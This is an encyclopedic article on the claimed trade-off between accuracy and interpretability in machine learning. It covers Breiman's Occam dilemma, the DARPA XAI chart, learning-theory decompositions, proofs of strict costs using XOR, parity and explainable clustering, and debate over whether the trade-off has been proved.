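# The accuracy-interpretability trade-off in machine learning

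## Accuracy, interpretability and the claim that they conflict

The accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the claim that the machine learning models that predict best are the ones people understand least, so anyone who wants an understandable model must accept more wrong predictions. Machine learning uses computers to build predictive models from data. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will die or be readmitted, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. In all of these settings, someone may want to know how a model arrived at its answer. If the claim is right, using a model they can understand would mean misjudging more borrowers, patients and defendants, who would bear some of the harm.

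### Learning from past cases

A lender might have records of 10,000 past loans. Each record contains inputs, such as the applicant's age, income, debt ratio and number of late payments, and a label, which is whether the loan ended in repayment or default. Supervised learning uses these records to find a rule, called a model, that predicts labels from inputs well enough to use on applicants whose outcome nobody knows yet. The records are tabular data, which comes in rows and columns. Each column has its own meaning, unlike a single pixel in a photograph.

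The search needs a way to score candidates and a stock of candidates to score. A loss function does the scoring. For a yes-or-no label the usual loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one; for a numerical label it is usually the squared difference between prediction and truth. The stock of candidates is the hypothesis class, the set of models from which the learning method may choose, for instance all decision trees with at most eight end points. In the notation of Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, a learning algorithm looks through a hypothesis class H and returns

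h* = argmin over h in H of L̂(h),

where L̂(h) is the average loss of model h on the past cases.

Accuracy means performance on cases outside the training data, which are the cases used to fit the model. A low loss on the training data is weak evidence of accuracy, because a flexible enough model can memorise those cases. So the lender fits the model on 8,000 loans and keeps back 2,000 as test data. If the model misjudges 300 of the 2,000, its estimated error rate on new cases is 15%. Statisticians call the expected error rate on new cases the model's risk, which is unrelated to the riskiness of a borrower. The 15% estimate holds only as long as future applicants resemble past ones. It also needs a baseline for comparison. If a fifth of borrowers default, a lender who predicts repayment for everybody is wrong 20% of the time without using a model.

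### Six kinds of model

The same loan records can yield models that look nothing like each other. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the applicant decides the case. With invented figures, it might run:

- If the applicant made three or more late payments last year, predict default.
- Otherwise, if debt exceeds half of income and the applicant's accounts are on average under two years old, predict default.
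- Otherwise, predict repayment.

A small decision tree arranges its rules in branches rather than a single list. Each fork tests one input, and the tree reaches a prediction for an applicant after perhaps three tests.

The lender's scorecard adds up points: two for one late payment, five for more than one, and three for a high debt ratio. The lender refuses applicants who score six or more. Real credit scores developed from this kind of model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO sorted inputs such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments into ranges, then trained its models by logistic regression. This method adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing it.

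A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the points with curves, one for each input:

log-odds of default = b + f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(debt ratio) + …

The log-odds are a rescaled probability, and each f is a curve that the lender can plot and inspect. If every curve is a straight line, the GAM is an ordinary linear model; if every curve is a staircase, it is a scorecard. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of criminal reoffending, where the predicted probability should fall with age and then level off. A GAM can follow that shape, but a linear model can't, because its log-odds must change by the same amount for every year of age.

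A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. The algorithm builds them one at a time, each time giving more weight to the cases that the earlier trees got wrong. Any one tree may be easy to read, but to trace a single refusal, the lender would have to follow the applicant down all of them. Age might matter in one tree only for people with high debts and in another only for people with low incomes.

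A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Even a small network with ten inputs, two layers of fifty units and one output has 3,151 adjustable numbers, and a loan officer would not recognise any of them as standing for anything.

People usually call the rule list, the small tree, the scorecard and the GAM interpretable, and the ensemble and the network opaque. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, trace such judgments to a model's size, the kind of representation it uses, and how complex the interactions between its inputs are. The first four models are small or can be read one part at a time. Their parts correspond to named things, such as a late payment. Their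 inputs either do not interact or interact visibly, as debt and account age do in the rule list's second line.

### What "interpretable" might mean

For the purposes of the trade-off claim, a model is interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that a given audience can follow how it reaches its predictions. A black box is a model that people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a ten-line credit scorecard is a black box to borrowers if the lender keeps it secret, and the secrecy does not make it more accurate.

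That definition is one choice among many. Lipton's survey of the research found that authors used the word freely and meant different things by it. He divided the meanings into two families. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he distinguished three levels of it:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
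- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will settle on a unique solution.

The other family is post-hoc interpretability, in which a separate method explains a finished model's predictions without changing the model. The explanation may be a sentence of text, an image showing which pixels mattered, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case, or a set of similar past cases. Lipton observes that humans are interpretable only in this way, because they give reasons for their decisions but nobody can inspect the mechanism.

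The distinction matters a great deal for the trade-off. A lender who explains a neural network after training keeps the network and all its accuracy. Only a demand for transparency narrows the choice of model, so only that demand can cost accuracy, unless the lender insists on a type of explanation that some models cannot supply. (Whether post-hoc explanations are faithful enough to do the job is a separate dispute.)

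Lipton's levels also conflict with the usual sorting of model types into interpretable and uninterpretable. A tree with thousands of forks is not simulatable as a whole, even if each applicant passes only a dozen of them. A linear model with enough inputs, or a long enough rule list, can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. The weights of a linear model can also be harder to interpret than they look. In a model of flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with deep networks (neural networks with many layers), and the inputs then lose their intuitive meaning even though the model's form stays simple.

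Later work has not agreed on a definition of interpretability. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, choose not to propose another one and treat interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on the person judging and on the task. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for an understanding of a model's structure and "explainability" for the ability to connect that structure with what a science already knows, though they leave open whether these are good definitions. Leblanc and Germain use "explainability" for methods that produce explanations, so two authors who both say that explainability reduces accuracy may be making different claims.

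### Breiman's dilemma

The best-known early statement of the trade-off comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. A random forest is a collection of trees, typically a hundred or so, each grown with some randomness, and its prediction is the class that most of the trees predict.

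The grades rested on a comparison over ten data sets. On the five small ones Breiman left out a random tenth of the data, fitted a single tree and a forest to the rest, measured both on the part left out, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. The five larger ones came with their own test data. The forest had the lower error on all ten, by very different margins:

| Data set | Single tree, test error | Forest, test error |
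|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Using the single tree would have produced more than three times as many mistakes on the letter data, but only about one extra mistake per hundred patients on the diabetes data.

These differences are real, but they are between forests and trees built by one algorithm, CART, which Breiman had helped to invent. CART chooses one split at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. Rudin holds that accurate and interpretable models usually exist for data with noisy outcomes. She objects that Breiman treated CART's performance as that of decision trees in general. Breiman's comparison included no scorecards or GAMs. His other example was that linear regression is usually less accurate than neural networks, but he gave no figures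 with this claim.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), objected at the time. He wrote in a published comment that he had tried many ways to complicate a scorecard and that none improved its results on test data. As Rudin recounts, Hoadley's scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception. Neither could tell from his own cases whose experience was typical. Hoadley's models also used roughly thirty characteristics of each borrower, so a loan officer could read a model piece by piece but would have had trouble keeping all of it in mind at once.

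Breiman, the most quoted source for the trade-off, recommended a post-hoc method rather than a compromise: aim for accuracy first, then try to understand the result. He thought the choice between accuracy and interpretability was the wrong way to frame the problem, since the purpose of a model is to give reliable information about how inputs relate to outcomes, and a poor predictor gives little of it. His example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which Breiman's biostatistician friends told him doctors could interpret, lowered this to 17.4%, and a random forest lowered it to 12.3%. Two variables ranked as most important by the regression's weights, yet a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, higher than predicting survival for everyone. Breiman then measured how much the forest's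 errors rose when he scrambled each variable in turn. Two other variables ranked highest by this measure, and either one by itself gave an error of 14.3%.

### The DARPA chart

Many people know the claim from a chart. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on explainable artificial intelligence. The invitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It gave deep learning as an example of high performance with little explainability and decision trees as an example of the reverse, but cited no study for the contrast. The next day the programme's manager showed prospective applicants a chart. The chart, in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), plots the names of learning techniques with prediction accuracy on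 the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning is at the upper left and decision trees are at the lower right, and the techniques overall appear to follow a line that falls as explainability increases.

The chart was not based on data. Gunning marked it "(notional)", and Gunning and Aha kept the word when they published a version in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019. The axes have no units. The chart doesn't specify a task, although the technique that is most accurate on photographs may not be the most accurate on loan records. It doesn't specify an audience either, although a data scientist and a borrower will not find the same models clear. It doesn't name rule lists, scorecards or GAMs, even though the invitation to applicants mentions rule lists as a promising kind of interpretable model. Gunning and Aha also hold that the effectiveness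 of explanations can only be judged by experiments with human users, but their programme held its first formal evaluations in the autumn of 2018, two years after the chart, so the positions on the horizontal axis could not have come from those evaluations.

This was acceptable in a funding pitch. DARPA drew the line to fund research that would move it, and asked for techniques that would be more explainable while still performing well. But the chart then spread through the research literature without that context. Leblanc and Germain reproduce eight versions of it and object to giving any type of model a fixed position. Linear models, for example, include formulas with three terms and formulas with ten thousand, and a person can follow only the short ones.

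Crook and colleagues make the more careful claim that, for some real-world tasks, an increase in a model's performance necessarily decreases its explainability, and vice versa. This is much weaker than the chart, which suggests a rule for all tasks, but a table of test errors still could not establish that the trade-off is necessary.

The claim that accuracy and interpretability conflict is partly mathematical and partly empirical. Definitions and proofs can establish, without any loan records, whether restricting a learner to models that people can follow raises the lowest error it can reach, whatever the data. Actual data are needed to tell a lender how many more mistakes the best available scorecard makes than the best available ensemble, and whether the answer changes when the inputs are images or text. Both questions concern models alone. Fazelpour draws attention to the common assumption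 that a trade-off between two properties of a model is a conflict between the values those properties stand for. A lender wants sound decisions and fair treatment of applicants, and the model is only one part of the process that produces them. Whether a less accurate model makes that process worse depends on how its users act on what they understand.

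## Interpretability as a restriction on which models may be chosen

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) analyses how requiring interpretability affects accuracy without defining interpretability. It models the requirement as a restriction on which models the learner may choose. Suppose a judge labels each model in the hypothesis class H as interpretable or not. The models labelled interpretable form a subset, H_int, and the learner must choose from that subset.

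The judge can use any criterion she likes. If H contains decision trees, she might accept only those at most four forks deep. If H contains neural networks of various depths, she might accept only those without a hidden layer, which are linear models. For an image classifier, Dziugaite and colleagues suggest accepting a network only if a group of people find that the image regions that most influence its output make sense. The accepted networks still form a subset of H, even though nobody could write down a formula for it. H treats models that are written differently as distinct, even if their predictions are identical, so the judge may reject a tree with a thousand redundant forks and accept a three-fork tree that makes the same predictions.

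This set-up classes every model as either interpretable or not, so it ignores degrees of interpretability and disagreements between judges. It also ignores that a single prediction can be easy to follow even when the model as a whole is not. The judge must decide which models are interpretable without looking at the training data. If a lender fits twenty models and then lets how well they fit influence which ones he counts as interpretable, he has used the data twice, and the guarantees below about learning from limited data no longer apply.

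### The subset inequality

Write R(h) for the risk of model h, its expected error rate on new cases. Then

min over h in H of R(h) ≤ min over h in H_int of R(h).

The best model in H_int is also in H, so the best model in H is at least as good. Fazelpour writes the same inequality with the average loss on past cases in place of risk, and the same argument proves it.

Nothing in the proof depends on interpretability. The inequality is a rather weak result, and it would hold just as well if the judge accepted models by an arbitrary rule, because it follows from having fewer models to choose from.

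The inequality is not strict, so restricting the choice of models does not always reduce accuracy. If repayment depended only on whether a borrower had made three or more late payments, a one-line rule list would be the best model in any class that contained it, and restricting the lender to short rule lists would not reduce accuracy.

The inequality also compares the best models in the two classes, which the lender never sees. He has a model that an algorithm picked using a finite number of past loans. Even if the best model in a large class is excellent, the algorithm may pick a poor one.

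Finally, the inequality applies only when one class contains the other, and many familiar comparisons don't meet that condition. "Predict default when debt exceeds half of income" is a linear rule, but a tree that tests debt and income separately can only approximate its slanted boundary with a staircase. A tree with two forks can predict default for the youngest and oldest applicants but not for those in between, which no linear rule on age can do. Since neither class contains the other, the inequality doesn't rank them. The same is true of Breiman's comparison of logistic regression with a random forest on the hepatitis patients. If the two classes were pooled into a single H, the inequality would show only that the pool's best model is at least as good as the best regression and the best forest, not which of those two is better.

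### Approximation error and estimation error

To get from the best model to the model that the lender actually has, Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard decomposition from statistical learning theory:

risk of the learned model = lowest risk in the class + (risk of the learned model − lowest risk in the class).

The first term is the approximation error, which depends on the model class and the data distribution, and more data won't reduce it. The bracket is the estimation error, the extra risk that comes from having limited data. By the subset inequality, restricting the choice to interpretable models can raise the approximation error but not lower it. The restriction may well lower the estimation error, so the total may rise or fall.

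Estimation error arises because some models fit the training cases by luck. Suppose the algorithm picks the model ĥ with the lowest training loss, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation, and let h* be the best model in the class. Let G be the largest gap, over all models in the class, between training loss L̂ and true risk R. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + G ≤ L̂(h*) + G ≤ R(h*) + 2G.

The first and last steps use the definition of G, and the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest training loss in the class. So the estimation error is at most 2G. Restricting the class leaves fewer models that could fit the training data by luck, so G cannot increase.

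The possible size of G depends on the number of training cases, m, and on how flexible the class is. A common measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, V, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Linear rules on two inputs can label three suitably placed cases in all eight ways but cannot label any four in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. With high probability, G is at most of the order of the square root of V/m, so four times as much data halves the bound.

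This is an upper limit on estimation error, and a particular learning method may do much better. Restricting the choice of models guarantees a lower limit. The error itself usually falls too, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

Dziugaite and colleagues go through what can happen:

- The restriction causes a loss when data are plentiful relative to the flexibility of the large class and the best interpretable model is clearly worse than the best model overall. Estimation error is small for both classes, so the difference in approximation error decides the outcome.
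- It makes no appreciable difference when data are plentiful and the two best models are about equally good, or when the drop in estimation error happens to cancel the rise in approximation error.
- It brings a gain when data are scarce enough for the drop in estimation error to exceed the rise in approximation error. The learner does better because it has fewer opportunities to be misled.

Which class is more accurate can depend on the amount of data alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that the large class has an approximation error of 0.10 and the interpretable class 0.13. With 500 training cases, their estimation errors are 0.08 and 0.02 respectively, and both errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases.

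| Training cases | Large class | Interpretable class | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26 | 0.13 + 0.04 = 0.17 | Interpretable |
| 500 | 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 | 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.15 | Interpretable |
| 2,000 | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 | 0.13 + 0.01 = 0.14 | Tie |
| 8,000 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.13 + 0.005 = 0.135 | Large |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.13 | Large |

Two analysts studying the same population of borrowers could report opposite results, one with 500 loans and the other with 8,000. The sample size at which the two classes tie depends heavily on the gap in error between their best models. If the interpretable class had an approximation error of 0.11 instead of 0.13, the tie would move from 2,000 loans to 18,000, and with no gap the large class would never catch up.

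When the lowest risk in a class is close to zero, the class's estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of the usual 1/√m, which learning theorists call a fast rate. If the large class contains a nearly perfect model and the interpretable class does not, only the large class learns at the fast rate. Suppose the large class has an approximation error of 0 and the interpretable class 0.03, with estimation errors of 0.08 and 0.02 at 500 cases as before. The two classes tie at 2,000 cases again if both learn at the usual rate, but at about 890 if the large class learns at the fast rate. So interpretable models lose their small-sample advantage soonest on problems that some complicated model can solve almost perfectly.

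### When the restriction costs something, and how much

Fazelpour turns the subset picture into a condition for a trade-off. He takes the set of all models whose loss is within a margin ε of the best, which statisticians call the Rashomon set:

{h in H : L̂(h) ≤ L̂(h*) + ε}.

A trade-off exists when this set contains no interpretable model. If it contains even one, the lender can have that model and give up at most ε. Fazelpour warns against assuming in advance that the set has none, since models with nearly the same loss can differ a great deal in form. (The next section takes up why simple models so often turn up among them.)

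Whether there is a trade-off depends on the margin of extra error a lender tolerates. In the table above, with unlimited data, the best interpretable model makes three more errors per hundred cases than the best model overall, so a lender faces a trade-off if its margin is one error per hundred but not if it is five. The answer also depends on which cases are used to measure the loss. Fazelpour defines the Rashomon set by the loss on past cases. With 500 loans, a flexible model class may fit those loans far better than any scorecard does but predict new ones worse. A Rashomon set based on the training loans could then exclude every interpretable model and suggest a trade-off, even though the scorecard would misjudge fewer new borrowers.

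The condition also covers some demands that sound like requests for an explanation after training. For example, a hospital may require a reliable confidence interval for every prediction. The theory behind such intervals is currently firmer for linear and logistic models than for deep networks, so the requirement favours the simpler models even though it doesn't specify a type of model.

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a curve. They give each model m a cost c(m), such as its number of misclassified cases, and an interpretability loss L(m), which is higher for models that are harder to follow. For every level ℓ they then solve

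minimise c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ.

As ℓ rises, the learner can use more complicated models, and the lowest achievable cost falls or stays the same. The resulting curve is called the price of interpretability for the given data set, class of models and definition of L.

The definition makes a real difference. The obvious choice for L is a count of parts, such as the forks in a tree or the non-zero weights in a linear model. Bertsimas and colleagues show what the count misses with a model that estimates a child's age from height and weight, both on a standardised scale:

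age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight.

Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts children's age from their height and weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, and both are higher in older children, yet weight has a negative coefficient. A model with no inputs has an error of 2.04. Reading the height term first gives a partial model with an error of 1.13, while reading the weight term first gives one with an error of 4.74, although both orders end with the same two-term model. The same paper also compares two trees for classifying iris species. Each has three splits and misclassifies two of fifty flowers, but the first split alone classifies most flowers correctly in only one of them. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore prefer measures that also reward a model for being roughly right at each step of reading it.

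Their figures imply that the best model that uses height alone has an error of about 0.42, so going from two inputs to one raises the error by about 0.17.

### Proofs of a strict price

The subset inequality does not establish whether requiring interpretability ever lowers the best achievable accuracy. Given a definition of interpretability, it is easy to construct cases where it does.

Consider a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, a relation that logicians call exclusive or, XOR for short. Let all four positions of the switches be equally common, and suppose that only linear rules count as interpretable. A linear rule predicts "on" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where each x is 1 for up and 0 for down. To be right every time, it would need

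- b ≤ 0 (both down, lamp off),
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 (one up, lamp on),
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (both up, lamp off).

Adding the two conditions for "on" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two for "off" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so every linear rule gets at least one of the four positions wrong. The rule "on if at least one switch is up" gets only one wrong, so the best linear rule is right 75% of the time, however much data is available.

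A scorecard also reaches at most 75% accuracy, and so does a GAM, because its curve for an input with only two values is a pair of numbers. A GAM with an added term for the pair of switches classifies every case correctly, as does a tree with two levels of splits. Requiring an interpretable model therefore lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points if "interpretable" means linear, and not at all if it means a small tree.

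Limiting a decision tree's depth can reduce its accuracy to chance. An example is the parity function, which can be pictured as a lamp that is on when an odd number of its n switches are up (XOR is parity with n = 2). Suppose all 2ⁿ combinations of switch positions are equally common. A tree with at most n − 1 forks on any path leaves at least one switch unchecked on the way to each end point. Flipping that switch changes the lamp but not the end point, so the combinations at each end point are split evenly between lamp on and lamp off, and any prediction there is wrong half the time. With ten switches, a tree nine levels deep is right only half the time, while a tree with ten levels and 1,024 end points is always right.

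Small trees fail on parity, but a child could apply the rule by counting the switches that are up and checking whether the number is odd. Tree size measures how hard a function is to express with questions about one input at a time, not how hard it is for a person to understand. A proof that small trees fail on parity therefore doesn't show that people must give up accuracy to understand how the lamp works.

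One way to avoid favouring trees is to measure a model by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its predictions. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines the interpretable functions as those with a program of at most k bits. Parity qualifies easily because its program is short, but most functions do not qualify, because there are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs within the limit. For example, the combinations of ten yes-or-no inputs can be labelled in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, and programs of up to 1,000 bits can produce fewer than one in eight million of these labellings. However, nearly all of the labellings are patternless, and nobody would build a predictive model for data without a pattern. A short program can also be hard to read.

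Rao also proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from the model on some inputs. This is close to true by definition, since a short program that always agreed with the model would be a short program for the model. The result concerns an explanation's fidelity to the model, not its accuracy about the world. Suppose a network misjudges 15% of borrowers and a scorecard disagrees with the network on 4% of all borrowers. The scorecard's error rate could be anywhere from 11% to 19%, depending on which of the two is right when they disagree.

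Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplicity causes a strict loss for a much wider class of models. They consider a college, lender or employer that ranks applicants by a score and accepts the top fraction. A function f gives each applicant's true qualification. A simple score groups applicants into cells by fixing the values of some inputs and ignoring the rest, then assigns everyone in a cell the cell's average value of f. Short decision trees and decision lists have this structure, as does any score that drops some inputs.

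Suppose a college has equal numbers of four kinds of applicant (the figures are invented):

| Grades | Essay | True qualification | Score without the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 4 | 3 |
| Low | Strong | 3 | 2 |
| High | Weak | 2 | 3 |
| Low | Weak | 1 | 2 |

If the college ignores the essays and admits half of the applicants, it takes everyone with high grades, and their average qualification is 3. If it used the essays, it would take everyone who wrote a strong one, and the average would be 3.5. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that whenever a simple score puts applicants with different qualifications in the same cell, some more complex score does at least as well at every admission rate and strictly better at some rate. The more complex score also admits at least as many applicants from a disadvantaged group, and strictly more at some rate.

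The result is strict and general, but it assumes that f is known, so it concerns approximation error. A college that had to estimate the value of essays from fifty past students might rank applicants less accurately if it used essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that learning methods often settle on simpler models because these do better on new cases. They also stress that they use a particular definition of simplicity, and that simplification is only one way to make a model interpretable.

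### The price of a readable clustering

The most exact results on how much worse a model can get when it must be interpretable come from clustering, in which an algorithm sorts unlabelled points into k groups, such as a supermarket's customers into types. There are no labels to predict, so the loss measures how spread out the groups are. In k-means, it is the sum of squared distances from each point to the mean of its group. In k-medians, it is the sum of distances from each point to the median of its group, where each distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each input. The best grouping may depend on every input at once, which makes it hard to say why a given customer belongs to a particular group.

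Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, require the groups to come from a decision tree with k leaves, one per group, where each split compares a single input with a threshold. They measure how much this restriction worsens the clustering by dividing the k-means or k-medians objective of the best tree-based grouping by that of the best unrestricted grouping, on the data set where this ratio is largest.

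For two groups, the tree is a single question, such as whether a customer spends more than a certain amount per week. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the best single question always gives an objective value of at most 2 times the optimum for k-medians and 4 times for k-means. They also construct data with d inputs on which every single question gives at least 2 − 1/d times the optimum for k-medians and 3(1 − 1/d)² times for k-means. These lower bounds approach 2 and 3 as d grows. Because they hold for every possible question, a better algorithm cannot eliminate the gap.

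Their upper and lower bounds were further apart for more groups, and others have since tightened them. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) nearly settled the k-medians case in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*.

| | Worst-case price for k groups, 2020 | Worst-case price for k groups, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| k-medians | Between order log k and order k | About ln k |
| k-means | Between order log k and order k² | Between order k and order k ln ln k |

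For k-medians, the restriction multiplies the total distance from points to their centres by at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)), where k is the number of groups. This bound is 2 for two groups, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred. A simple procedure achieves it on average. It starts from a good unrestricted grouping and adds random cuts that separate the groups' centres until each centre has its own end point.

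Limiting a tree's depth can increase the clustering error far more than requiring a tree alone does. The best way to divide the points (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) into four groups is to put each point by itself, which gives an error of zero. Any threshold on one input separates only one of the last three points from the rest, so a tree needs three questions in a row to produce this grouping. A tree limited to two in a row leaves a pair of points together, so its error is positive and the ratio of its error to the optimum is infinite. Dasgupta and colleagues prove the same for any number of groups k, showing that some data sets need a tree k − 1 levels deep.

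A clustering tree can fit the data poorly because of the limits of its shape or because the algorithm that built it chose bad splits. One example has two tight groups of 500 points each and two outliers far above them, one over each group. The best tree first splits off the outliers. A standard algorithm, ID3, first splits the two large groups from each other, which also separates the outliers. With only three leaves, it must then put an outlier in with one of the large groups, and its error grows without limit as the outliers move away. Using ID3 to measure how much error the tree shape causes would therefore overstate it.

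These penalties are worst cases over all possible data. Gupta and colleagues remark that practical data often allow good tree-shaped groupings. The penalty again depends on how explainability is defined. *SpEx* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, notes that one extended kind of tree can reproduce any k-means grouping exactly, though the result is arguably less explainable.

### When small trees can approximate a model

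XOR and parity are single examples. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies more generally when a small tree can approximate a complicated function. The target can be any function with yes-or-no outputs, such as the decisions of a neural network. Each fork in the tree uses a question from a fixed set of simple ones, such as "is this input above this threshold?", and the tree's depth is the largest number of questions used on any case. The paper examines how deep the tree must be if it may differ from the target on at most a share ε of cases and the cases may come from any distribution.

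One would expect a whole range of answers, with the depth growing slowly for some targets and quickly for others as ε shrinks. Bressan and colleagues prove that, provided the stock of questions has a finite VC dimension, there are only three possibilities:

- Not approximable. For some distribution of cases, trees of any size keep disagreeing with the target on more than some fixed share.
- Approximable but not interpretable. For every distribution and every ε some tree is good enough, but no limit on depth that depends on ε alone will hold for all distributions.
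- Uniformly interpretable. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every ε.

They illustrate this with a disc in the plane, where the target is "yes" for points inside the disc. If the trees may test only a point's horizontal position, they give the same answer for a point in the disc and one directly above it, so the disc is not approximable. If they may test which side of any straight line a point lies on, they can approximate the disc as closely as one likes, but they need more lines as the cases crowd closer to its edge. The disc is then approximable but not interpretable. Suppose instead that no cases ever fall in a thin ring just outside the disc. A polygon with a fixed number of sides can then be drawn around the disc with its edges inside the ring, and a tree that checks those sides one by one classifies every case correctly, however the cases are otherwise distributed.

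The proof rules out anything in between by considering whether trees of some fixed depth d can beat a coin toss by a fixed amount on every distribution. If no such depth exists, then for every depth there is a distribution on which trees of that depth barely beat the coin. Mixing these distributions, with less and less weight on the harder ones, produces a single distribution for which no fixed depth is enough. If such a depth does exist, then for any finite sample, a vote among a fixed number r of these trees classifies every example correctly. This is the idea behind boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one. Stacking the r trees turns the vote into a single tree of depth at most r × d. Neither r nor d depends on ε or on the distribution, so the depth is constant.

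Bressan and colleagues extend the result to other measures of complexity, including the size of a logical circuit. If the set of questions has an infinite VC dimension, they can show only that the depth grows at most logarithmically as ε shrinks.

The theory shows when a decision tree of limited depth can achieve a tolerable error rate, and when no depth limit is enough. But "interpretable" here means only that the depth is bounded, and the bound may be enormous. Parity on twenty switches counts as uniformly interpretable because a tree twenty levels deep is always right, yet that tree has over a million leaves. The logarithmic bound has d/(2γ²) as a factor, where d is the depth of the trees and γ is the amount by which they beat a coin flip. With trees of depth 2 that beat it by a tenth, this factor is 100, so the guarantee allows a tree several hundred questions deep. The theorems also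 establish only that good trees exist, not how much data or computing time a learner would need to find one.

### Is there a proof of the trade-off?

Grote and Buchholz write in *Shaking up the dogma* that philosophers and computer scientists often take the trade-off for granted, but that they themselves are "not aware of any actual proof" that it exists. They list Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy among those who take it for granted, which is unfair because that paper's case analysis allows for a loss, a gain or no difference. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, still says that there has been no formal study of the statistical cost of interpretability. Dziugaite and colleagues opened their 2020 paper with the same complaint, and that paper was a start on such a study.

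Whether Grote and Buchholz are right depends on which claim the proof is supposed to establish. The claim that interpretable models are always less accurate has no proof because it is false. The lender whose borrowers default exactly when they have made three late payments is a counterexample, and so is the two-level tree for XOR. There are many proofs that some fixed kind of readable model is strictly worse on some data, and several predate their paper. The proof for the linear rule on the staircase lamp takes only a few lines of algebra. Grote and Buchholz seem to have in mind a statement that covers interpretability in general, which nobody has proved.

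They give two reasons why such a proof would be hard to find. First, interpretability is vague, or at least dependent on context, while accuracy has a narrow definition. Second, interpretability is a means to other ends, such as detecting bias or justifying a decision, while accuracy is valuable in itself to anyone who wants true beliefs. The vagueness is a serious obstacle, because every proof above replaces interpretability with a stand-in (linearity, depth, program length, cells of applicants), and parity shows that a stand-in can differ greatly from what people can understand. The second reason is less of an obstacle to a proof about models, since a theorem can be about a means, but it limits what the theorem would imply for someone who cares about the ends.

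Grote and Buchholz contrast this with fairness, where an impossibility theorem, which they credit to Kleinberg and co-authors, shows that two measures of fairness generally can't both hold. Equalised odds requires the same error rates in both groups, while predictive parity requires positive predictions to be equally reliable in both. Suppose 20% of borrowers in group A default and 40% in group B, and a model flags 70% of future defaulters and 15% of future repayers in each group, which satisfies equalised odds. Among 1,000 borrowers in group A, it flags 140 who will default and 120 who will repay, so 54% of its flags are right. Among 1,000 in group B, it flags 280 who will default and 90 who will repay, so 76% are right. This mismatch follows arithmetically whenever the groups default at different rates and the model makes both kinds of mistake.

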